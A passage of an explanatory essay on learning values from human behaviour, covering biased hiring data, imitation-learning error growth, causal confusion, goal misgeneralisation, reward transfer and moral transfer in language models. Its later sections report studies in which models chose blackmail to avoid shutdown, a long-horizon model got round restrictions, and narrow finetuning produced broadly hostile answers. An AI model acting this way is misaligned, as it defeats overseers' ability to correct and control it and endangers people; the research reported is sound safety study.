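*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning each AI system with standards appropriate to its social role, which everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on. A recruiting assistant would then follow the norms of a good recruiter, who assesses whether applicants can do the job, and would give no weight to the manager's wish for northern company. The paper also criticises current practice for mixing up judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. This suggests asking raters whether a choice was fair rather than which applicant they prefer, because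 a rater who prefers the northerner might still admit that choosing him was unfair.

Yet the town may already have a settled idea that a good recruiter looks after northerners. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can object that southerners never agreed to this, but only because they think southerners are entitled to a say. Gabriel says explicitly that the procedures he takes from political theory start from the conviction that people are free and equal. This premise is attractive, and much easier to defend than "machines ought to do what people do". But a northerner who believed in northern privilege would deny it, and a learner couldn't get it from watching him.

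### What a filter assumes

The designers of the cooking-game agents suggested filtering out discriminatory behaviour before a machine learns from it. The same three critics, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, anticipated this suggestion in an earlier paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019). They accept that shielding a machine from bad conduct is reasonable, but say that its norms then come from its trainers' principles rather than from observed human values. They therefore argue that the trainers should formulate those principles carefully and justify them.

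Suppose the designer filters the hiring records by removing the 100 decisions in which a manager hired a northerner after an openly prejudiced remark. That leaves 600 northerners and 300 southerners, so northerners still win 67% of the time. A machine that learned from these records and always took the option it scored higher would still pick the northerner in every tie. To remove the preference completely, the designer would have to delete another 300 decisions in favour of northerners. But the applicants were equally qualified, so these decisions need not look wrong individually, and the designer could delete almost any 300 of them. The fault is in the overall rate, and the filter can correct it only if someone has decided that the right rate is 50%.

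Others might defend a target more favourable to southerners than 50%. If southerners attended worse schools, a southerner who is equally qualified on paper may have shown more ability, and a designer might also want to compensate for past exclusion. A learner can't tell from the records which target is right.

Leaving out information about group membership doesn't avoid the choice. Kim and colleagues discuss the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should save, which researchers used to infer how much people value different kinds of potential victims. If the designers kept race out of the scenarios, Kim and colleagues argue, the results would inaccurately describe a prejudiced culture. The results would also have no moral justification, because nobody would have evaluated the culture's other preferences, such as saving the young before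 the old.

Choosing demonstrators for their moral expertise raises the same issue, because someone has to identify the experts. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that professional ethicists' moral intuitions are about as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as other people's.

Kim and colleagues also doubt that filters or rules can justify learning norms from observed behaviour, because a machine that learns norms from the data that passes the filter still derives an "ought" from an "is". This seems too strong. Once a filter has excluded serious wrongs, people may reasonably make many of the remaining choices as they like, such as which side of a corridor to walk on. For these, "do what people here prefer" is a sensible moral premise, although it would be a terrible one for hiring. Kim and colleagues themselves say that pushing into traffic from a side street can be acceptable where local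 drivers expect it, and observation is the obvious way to find out what those drivers expect.

This also suggests that a designer should label the filtered decisions instead of deleting them. A machine trained without examples of favouritism can't predict that managers will practise it, or warn a southerner about it. The labels also let people who disagree with the filter see which decisions the designer condemned and ask why.

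## Does a learned reward still hold when the situation changes?

Even with carefully chosen demonstrations, a machine will meet situations that none of its demonstrators faced. Engineers call this difference between training and use "distribution shift". An early argument for IRL was that a reward function should hold up better under this shift than a record of actions.

### How copying goes wrong

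A robot might learn to guide a blind person along a pavement by copying recordings of a human guide. The guide never drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings contain no examples of correcting this. If the robot drifts, it is in a situation the recordings don't cover, and it is more likely to make another mistake.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates how such errors compound. Suppose the robot is walking H steps, goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and stays lost after its first mistake. That mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the robot then loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. For small ε, the average loss is about εH²/2. With ε = 0.1%, the robot loses on average 4.9 steps on a walk of 100 and 18.8 on a walk of 200, so doubling the distance almost quadruples the loss. A robot that recovered immediately from every mistake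 would lose only 0.1 steps on the shorter walk and 0.2 on the longer one.

A robot with a reward for keeping the person on the pavement could work out its own way back, because the reward also applies at the kerb.

However, the gap between the learner's performance and the demonstrator's doesn't always grow with H². Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is −ln p when the learner gave probability p to the action the demonstrator took, and so penalises confident mistakes heavily. They proved that the performance gap then grows only in proportion to H, provided that the demonstrator follows one rule throughout, without randomness, and the learner's model can represent that rule. The H² growth can return if the rule changes from step to step or the demonstrator's choices are partly random.

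With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the worst case is much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps for a broad class of cloning methods, and that longer demonstrations don't help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that a better learning procedure alone can't avoid this, and studies changes to how the robot acts and how engineers collect the data. But these are worst cases, and when Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, longer walks did not make the copy worse.

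Many moral choices, such as whether to stop and help someone, are discrete, so compounding errors may matter less for ethics than for steering. The bounds also compare the copy with its demonstrator in the same environment, so they don't establish how well a copied policy or a learned reward will work in a different one.

### Two reasons for the same help

A learned reward can fail in a new situation if two features always occurred together in training. For example, recordings might show a woman at a bus station who meets two kinds of people: elderly people who ask for help, and young people who don't. She helps 90% of the first group and 27% of the second. Helping takes 1 point of effort, and she may gain points because the person asked, because the person is elderly, or both. With β = 1, the gains minus the effort must equal ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 for the first group, so the gains add up to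 3.2, but any split of that total between asking and age fits the recordings equally well.

| Learned reward | Chance of helping a young person who asks | Chance of helping an elderly person who doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 for asking, 0 for age | 90% | 27% |
| 0 for asking, 3.2 for age | 27% | 90% |
| 1.6 for each | 65% | 65% |

All three rewards fit the recordings equally well. A machine that used the second and always took the option with the higher reward would walk past every young person who asked. Many learning programs break such ties by choosing small weights, which here would give 1.6 for each, but nothing the woman did supports that choice over the others.

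More recordings of the same two groups wouldn't distinguish the two rewards, but a few encounters with young people who ask for help could. Each time she helps one, the odds of the first reward against the second rise by a factor of 0.9/0.27, or about 3.3. If she helps three times, the odds rise about 37-fold.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied this problem in behaviour cloning. The brake light that misled a learned reward in the earlier driving example can also mislead a network trained to copy the driver. A network trained with the dashboard masked learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well, so the extra information makes the driving worse. They produced the same effect in several simulated tasks by displaying the player's previous action. In Pong, the network trained with this display predicted the demonstrator's moves better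 than one trained without it, but it played worse.

They also reproduced results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989 on a measure where lower is better). But when driving, it covered less distance (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision figures varied a lot. Testing imitators on more recordings from the same demonstrator can therefore favour one that performs worse when it acts on its own.

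To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could use any subset of the features, then searched for the right subset. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, so 20 features give more than a million. To find the right one, the program can ask the demonstrator what she would do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or it can try out policies and measure their reward. At the bus station, it could ask the woman about a young person who wants help. Trying out policies on people who need help would be harder to justify, and would require a score for moral conduct that the designer doesn't have.

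The true cause may also be missing from the recordings. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the brake light. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), earlier remedies implicitly assume that such causes are present in the observations or that the learner can observe them directly. This assumption often fails when people act for moral reasons. The woman may help someone because of a promise she made last week, which no camera at the bus station recorded.

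Learning a reward doesn't prevent a system from relying on the wrong causes. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which rewards learned from pairwise preferences had this problem in three robot tasks, even with large numbers of preferences. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reports that adversarial imitation, which trains an imitator by scoring how closely its behaviour resembles the demonstrator's, also failed when the researchers added irrelevant variables. The paper's own method, which plans while acting, was much more robust.

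### Keeping the skill but not the goal

Even an agent trained on a correct reward can behave wrongly in a new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal.

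In another test, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape. In a third test, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned points only for opening them. It trained in mazes where chests outnumbered keys two to one. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, including ones it couldn't use.

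A wrong goal can be hard to notice from success rates. *CoinRun* (2023) rescored the coin experiment and found that a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, so an agent can often reach the coin without pursuing it. The standard trained agent did only 3.6 percentage points better, and it may have gained those points by getting stuck or killed less often.

More varied training helps, but nobody has found a general rule for how much is enough. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built three similar tasks and varied the proportion of levels in which the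 right and wrong goals required different behaviour. The wrong goal persisted until this proportion reached about 10% in two tasks and about 1% in the third.

They also explain why rare exceptions have so little effect. Suppose a simulated mouse earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores within 0.01 of the best possible average, so training that stops anywhere in that range may produce this mouse.

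Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is largest. The corner-seeking mouse's regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it isn't, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will keep moving the cheese out of the corner. They proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its score is also within ε of the best possible on any mixture of these levels.

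In practice, all the regret-based methods found the cheese when only 1% of mazes had it away from the corner. The strongest method worked even when the goals differed in only 1 level in 100,000, but it had to be given the best possible score for each level. When the same search program had to estimate that score, it did worse on the task with keys and chests than ordinary training did.

The method also needs a reliable reward in the unusual levels. A machine that learned from the woman at the bus station has no such reward for a young person who asks, because it can't decide that case. A designer could still use a similar search to find cases where the candidate rewards disagree, and then ask people to judge them.

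### When the same action leads somewhere else

Transfer can also fail when every feature keeps its meaning but actions have new consequences. Imagine a machine that learns to drive patients to a clinic. At a junction, the left road leads to the clinic and the right road to a dead end. The true reward is 1 for being at the clinic. An IRL program might instead learn a reward of 0 for turning left and −0.9 for turning right, with nothing for being at the clinic. Both rewards make the machine turn left.

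Now roadworks swap the roads, so the right-hand one leads to the clinic. A machine with the true reward turns right, but one with the learned reward still turns left and ends up in the dead end.

The learned reward is the true reward plus potential-based shaping terms, with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0.9 at the junction, 1 at the clinic and 0 at the dead end. Shaping was harmless in the lost-wallet case because each added term depended on the state that actually followed. Here the program has attached the terms to the actions, so they are still based on where the old roads led.

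Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this. Their program learns

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s is the present state and s′ the next one. The function h is meant to absorb the shaping, which leaves g as a reward that depends only on the state. They proved that a learned reward of this kind equals the true reward, apart from a constant, and so works under any transitions, if three conditions hold:

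- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly in the original environment.
- Any two states are linked, directly or through a chain of other states, where two states count as directly linked if some single state can lead to either of them in one step.

The last condition rules out settings where turns strictly alternate, because no state there can lead both to a state where it is my turn and to one where it is yours. Most everyday settings probably meet it. The second condition is unrealistic for human demonstrators, given how much goes wrong when the learner's model of how they choose is slightly inaccurate.

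The first condition is the most doubtful for ethics. A doctor who lies to calm a patient and one who calms her with the truth may leave her in the same state, and a reward that depends only on her state can't distinguish between the two doctors. The designer could add "the doctor has lied" to the description of the state. But this requires knowing in advance which past acts matter, and people judge acts by many things, including promises and intentions.

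In simulations, the method improved transfer. Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. An ant retrained with the learned reward turned round and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for an ant trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from the healthy ant. In a maze where the researchers moved a wall, only the agent with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

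However, the restriction lowered performance in a running task where the environment stayed the same. The state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840.

### Watching people in several environments

If the learner's data covers the junction both before and after the roadworks, it shows drivers switching from left turns to right turns. This switch fits a reward for reaching the clinic, but not a fixed penalty for turning right.

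In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) worked out when such comparisons are enough to recover the reward. With a single demonstrator, one number per state remains unknown, because the learner can give each state any value and still find a reward that explains the behaviour. A second demonstrator with the same reward doubles the number of unknowns but adds equations that link them. The learner can then recover the reward, apart from a constant, if and only if a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In a grid of 100 squares, the required rank is 199, which was reached by watching demonstrators at two levels of random slippage, or demonstrators with different discount factors in the same grid.

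No number of demonstrators is enough if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes regardless of what they do. People can't make it sunny, so their behaviour doesn't reveal how much they value sunshine.

A machine can often do without this information. Rolland and colleagues proved that any reward consistent with the demonstrations will work in a new environment if watching a demonstrator there wouldn't narrow down the reward any further. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent. After watching demonstrators under four different wind patterns, the learner still couldn't identify the reward, but it could act optimally under any other pattern.

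This reassurance depends on the machine having roughly the same powers as the people it watched. If it could control the wind, it would have to know which winds people want, and their behaviour in the grid would not show this. The same problem would arise for a system that could affect a whole city when its demonstrators could affect only their own street.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no condition for transfer with a graded measure. In each environment, some changes to the reward can't be detected from behaviour. The paper measures the angle between the sets of undetectable changes in two environments, ignoring the addition of a constant, which is undetectable in both. The larger the angle, the better a reward learned from both environments will transfer to any third one. A reward can also transfer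 approximately to environments close to the original. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on these theorems and scores a learned reward by its worst result across a set of environments, which is a sensible test when nobody knows where the system will be used.

All these guarantees require demonstrators who share a reward, or one person whose reward stays fixed while circumstances change. People make moral choices in many different circumstances, but their values often differ too. If a villager stops for strangers and a city-dweller doesn't, the villager may care more or may just have fewer strangers to help. Following one person through a change of job or income gives better evidence, but the change may also alter what that person values. In the cooking game, people who had just received help shared twice as many onions, which a fixed reward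 doesn't easily explain.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers one person who faces many tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking a car, and the person adds a private reward that stays the same across tasks, such as one for courtesy to other drivers. The learner tries to infer this private reward.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find each private value by repeated halving. Suppose the woman at the bus station puts a value between −1 and 1 on helping a young person. If she helps when she has to give up nothing, the value is at least 0. If she walks on when she would have to give up 0.5, the value is at most 0.5. If she then helps when she has to give up 0.25, the value is between 0.25 and 0.5. After ten such tasks, the range is only 0.002 wide. This would work for small favours, but nobody should stage emergencies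 to find out how large a payment would persuade someone to ignore them.

The learner can also take tasks as they come, proposing a policy for each one. The person demonstrates the right policy whenever the proposal is worse than the best by more than ε. Amin and colleagues proved that the number of corrections is at most proportional to d² ln(d/ε), where d is the number of features. For 10 features and ε = 0.1, the bound is 100 × ln 100 ≈ 461, times a constant.

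This is probably the most realistic arrangement for ethics, since children also learn from corrections. But the bound limits only how many mistakes the machine makes, and a single mistake could be irreversible. The bound also holds only if the person notices every serious mistake and can demonstrate the best alternative. When a moral problem is new to everyone, she may not know the best alternative.

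### Values that nobody has shown

Some values never appear in behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. He uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting such values from a limited sample of behaviour. The problem gets harder as machines become more capable, because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has reacted to before.

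Statistics can solve part of this problem. For example, Spotify uses other people's tastes to predict whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band. De Font-Reaulx argues that this won't work for unprecedented outcomes or for ones that depend heavily on a person's circumstances.

De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should also infer values from other values. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. In his formula, the value of an outcome is what it is worth for its own sake plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes.

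His main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to her, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.12 × 10 = 1.2. If she were already immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her, but a machine that had learned a reward of 1.2 for being vaccinated would still vaccinate her.

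The machine can also infer what Miriam values from what she chooses. If she gives up 0.6 points to get the vaccine, avoiding the flu must be worth at least 5 points to her. The machine can then predict that a new treatment that cuts her risk by 6 percentage points is worth at least 0.3 points to her, even though she has never been offered it.

De Font-Reaulx blames the neglect of this idea partly on how IRL researchers represent values. He thinks they confuse a person's basic rewards with the total value she puts on an outcome. IRL can arguably separate the two already, since the learner can assign a reward to good health and use the transition probabilities to explain why people get vaccinated. But those probabilities usually describe the world as the designer sees it, while de Font-Reaulx's proposal requires Miriam's own beliefs. If she wrongly thought the vaccine was useless, we couldn't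 tell from her refusal how much she minds the flu.

De Font-Reaulx supports the proposal with an argument and a formula, but leaves it to others to build it into IRL programs. The proposal would also inherit the ambiguity of ordinary IRL. Miriam may get vaccinated to protect her grandmother or because her employer insists, and we would predict her other choices differently depending on the reason. The same doubt applies to the donation test, since players who shared onions only to stop the calls for help might not give money to a poorer neighbour.

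De Font-Reaulx also raises the problem of desires that rest on false beliefs. Someone may want to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless. A machine that inferred this would still have to decide whether to help him get cigarettes, and de Font-Reaulx leaves the question open.

The scorpion is also an easy case, since almost everyone wants to stay healthy and hardly anyone has a reason to want a scorpion nearby. New moral problems often set one value against another. Suppose a device lets parents hear everything their teenager says, and this cuts the risk of a harm worth −100 points from 2% to 1%. The gain in safety is worth 1 point. A machine could infer from closed doors and locked diaries that families also value privacy. But the parents should want the device only if the loss of privacy counts for less than 1 point, and behaviour around doors and diaries is unlikely to show whether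 it counts for 0.8 or 1.2.

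## Do moral habits learned by language models carry over to new domains?

The cooking agents couldn't play the donation game until the researchers had translated the kitchen's features by hand. A language model doesn't need this help because its pretraining text describes people sharing food, money and credit, often in the same words, which gives it a broad concept of sharing. Training it on one kind of case can therefore change what it does in many others. Developers rely on this when they train a model to behave well, but bad behaviour can spread in the same way.

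### New cases of a familiar kind

The easiest transfer to test is from the training cases to more complicated ones of the same kind. Delphi, which researchers in Seattle first released in 2021, predicts how people would judge a short description such as "helping a friend". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training it on 1.7 million judgements, mostly by educated white Americans who do such tasks online. On examples kept out of training, Delphi matched people's judgements 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, with no special training for the task, matched them 79.5% of the time.

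Delphi also scored 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of the training data, at most 1,700 judgements. This suggests that the underlying language model supplied much of the relevant knowledge.

The team then wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context. Delphi judged killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. When added context changed people's verdicts, Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction, and they matched the size of the change 74.5% of the time. But Delphi still made mistakes that people rarely make, and Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of the unusual queries that cause them.

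Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that a system can predict moral verdicts without being good at ethics. Similarly, a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would repeat their mistakes. They also suspect that standard test cases are too easy, because the wording makes it obvious what matters morally. So they gave six language models and a group of lay people 12 published scenarios, followed by 12 new ones that mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. In each experiment, almost 600 assessors compared pairs of answers.

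The table shows how often each model's answer should beat the lay answer at identifying what matters. The percentages come from applying the two-option Boltzmann formula to the published coefficients.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
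| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |

The models lost their advantage on the new scenarios, and three of them did worse than the lay people. The experiment can't establish why. The models may have struggled to pick out the relevant details, or they may have done well on the published scenarios only because those were in their training data. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the models, since the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first answer. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

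Few other tests would have detected the problem. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that the evaluations mainly measure agreement with human judgements about curated scenarios.

### Other cultures and other groups of people

Delphi was less reliable on customs outside the United States. It correctly classed kissing on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam. But it classed eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean. Its language model's training text may well have described this custom, but training on the American judgements did little to make Delphi apply such knowledge.

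Jiang and colleagues also tested whether Delphi applied the same rights to everyone. They combined 213 social groups with 38 human rights to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. So part of the apparent prejudice may have been a description of how the world treats poor people. The rest persisted even when the statements were clearly about what rights people should have, for instance with homeless people and people from North Korea.

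More judgements can fill such gaps. The team collected questions that Delphi had got wrong in a public demonstration, many of them about social justice, and paid people to judge them. Training Delphi on these judgements reduced the 1.3% to 0.7%. The same remedy could work for table manners in India, but someone would have to notice the mistake and ask people who know the custom.

### From advice to action

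Going from talking about ethics to acting on it is a bigger step. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers as agents, meaning language models that work towards a goal by using tools such as email. In fictional scenarios where the models could reach their goal only by doing harm, they consistently chose harm over failure. In one scenario, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The models generally preferred ethical means when these were available, and Anthropic knew of no cases of this harmful behaviour in real use at the time.

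The models that chose blackmail could recognise it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical explanation, in which the model writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then proceeds because its goal matters more. A test that asked the model to classify the act would have missed the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, blame the training data for the company's Claude 4 models, in which nearly all the examples of harmless behaviour were conversations without tool use. They think that a model in an unfamiliar setting does what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do, and that text includes science fiction, where AIs often behave badly. One of their results supports this. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.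 Its good conduct seems to have depended partly on playing the same character it had played in conversations.

The same gap affected Anthropic's reward model. Kutasov and colleagues used it to select good examples of conduct in these scenarios, but training on them worked worse than training on examples picked by a language model told to exclude misconduct. The researchers believe the reward model was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in this setting.

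OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar problems in real use. During limited internal use, a model designed to work alone for very long periods got round restrictions in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and later restored limited access. The model's behaviour may have causes other than a failure to transfer values learned in conversation. Developers also train such models on rewards for completing tasks, which may teach them to work around obstacles. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so forgetting may explain some of the failures.

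### How bad conduct spreads

The clearest experiments on transfer train an existing model further on one narrow task and measure what else changes. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. This is behaviour cloning with a very narrow set of demonstrations.

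As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, or suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an annoying husband. GPT-4o without this training gave no such answers. After training, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

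The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. Training on secure code didn't have a similar effect, so the cause wasn't programming data in general. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't become broadly hostile. Most tellingly, the effect did not appear when the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a class about security. Only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed. The critics of 2017 complained that a learner that only observes actions would miss the intentions behind them, but here the effect seems to have depended on the intention that the examples implied.

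Other researchers produced the same effect without code, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. In a separate replication, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

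Even lists of numbers can have this effect. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and trained GPT-4o on the results without the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question's format resembled the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a version of this experiment that filtered out every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with negative associations. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, so removing every visibly bad example may not prevent misalignment.

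### Why would insecure code make a model hostile?

One explanation is that the model already has an internal feature for a malicious character, and training on insecure code strengthens it. Using sparse autoencoders, researchers in 2025 found that this training strengthened a feature they called a "toxic persona", which was then active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers put more weight on the intention implied by the data, or on properties of the training process.

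A calculation, which isn't from these papers, shows how a shared feature could have this effect. Suppose the log-odds that a model misbehaves when writing code are the sum of a general tendency and a code-specific one. The log-odds that it gives harmful medical advice are the sum of the same general tendency and a medicine-specific one. Both probabilities start at 0.1%, or −6.9 in log-odds. Training then raises the probability of misbehaviour in code to 80%, which increases its log-odds by 8.3, to 1.4.

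If the general tendency accounts for half of the increase, the log-odds for medicine rise to about −2.8, and the model gives harmful medical advice 6% of the time. If it accounts for four-fifths, the rate is 43%. The harm stays within programming only if the tendency specific to code accounts for the whole increase. The coding examples fit equally well however the increase is divided, and the recordings of the woman at the bus station left the same kind of ambiguity. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites an argument that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow kind, although it objects that studies of the effect use different data and training methods.

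Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but uneven across questions. They could use the network's activity on a question before the narrow training to partly predict how well the misaligned model would behave on it. This fits the idea that the effect depends on concepts the model already had.

### How solid is the finding?

Researchers have reproduced the basic effect many times, but its measured size depends on the method they use. In the original method, GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100, and follow-up work usually counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. If many answers scored 28, lowering the cut-off to 25 would remove them all from the count. Many studies also use fewer than ten questions.

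In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a stricter test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and compared each trained model with its original version. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same questions with good answers. They excluded test items from the same domain as the training, so a model trained on insecure code was not tested on requests for malware.

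The controls barely changed, which suggests that the bad answers caused the effect. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, which makes it less likely that narrow training simply turns models evil in one uniform way. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences may be chance.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment and then seemed to cure it almost immediately with a few good examples. The cure depended largely on the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning the same, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

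Most of this training data came from language models, which is the biggest gap for anyone who wants machines to learn from people. Betley and colleagues describe one experiment in which training on incorrect answers written by humans also produced broad misalignment, but the misaligned models tended to be incoherent as well. They add that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

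The proportion of bad examples matters too. In one follow-up, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code. If a similar threshold applies to other data, a few shoplifters among thousands of honest customers wouldn't be enough to cause the effect, but a system trained on a group that mostly behaves badly in one respect might become worse in others.

### How good conduct spreads

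Kutasov and colleagues looked for the opposite effect in Claude Sonnet 4, using three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. They then tried examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons, and finally conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

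| Added training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Resisting them, with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final revision of the answers | 19% |

The advice resembled the test much less than the other examples did, since it involved no tools and the AI had no goal of its own to protect. Yet it worked as well as the largest set of closer examples, with 1/28 as much data, and it led to better results on a broader set of tests.

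Training a model on cases close to the test can make it look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on these cases.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. Their results support this, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. To get examples with ethical reasoning, they gave the model extra instructions to be open, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so those examples may have differed in other ways too. The last row of the table also shows that advice about ethics isn't enough by itself. Most of the benefit came from having Claude revise each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's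 document on how Claude should behave.

In other experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary harmful requests also made safety training carry over slightly better to the scenarios with agents, even though the tools were of no use for those requests.

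Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models with its own tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating. The experiments show that good conduct can transfer widely, but they don't show that a model would learn it from watching people, because the demonstrators were mostly language models guided by a written document.

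### What counts as the same value?

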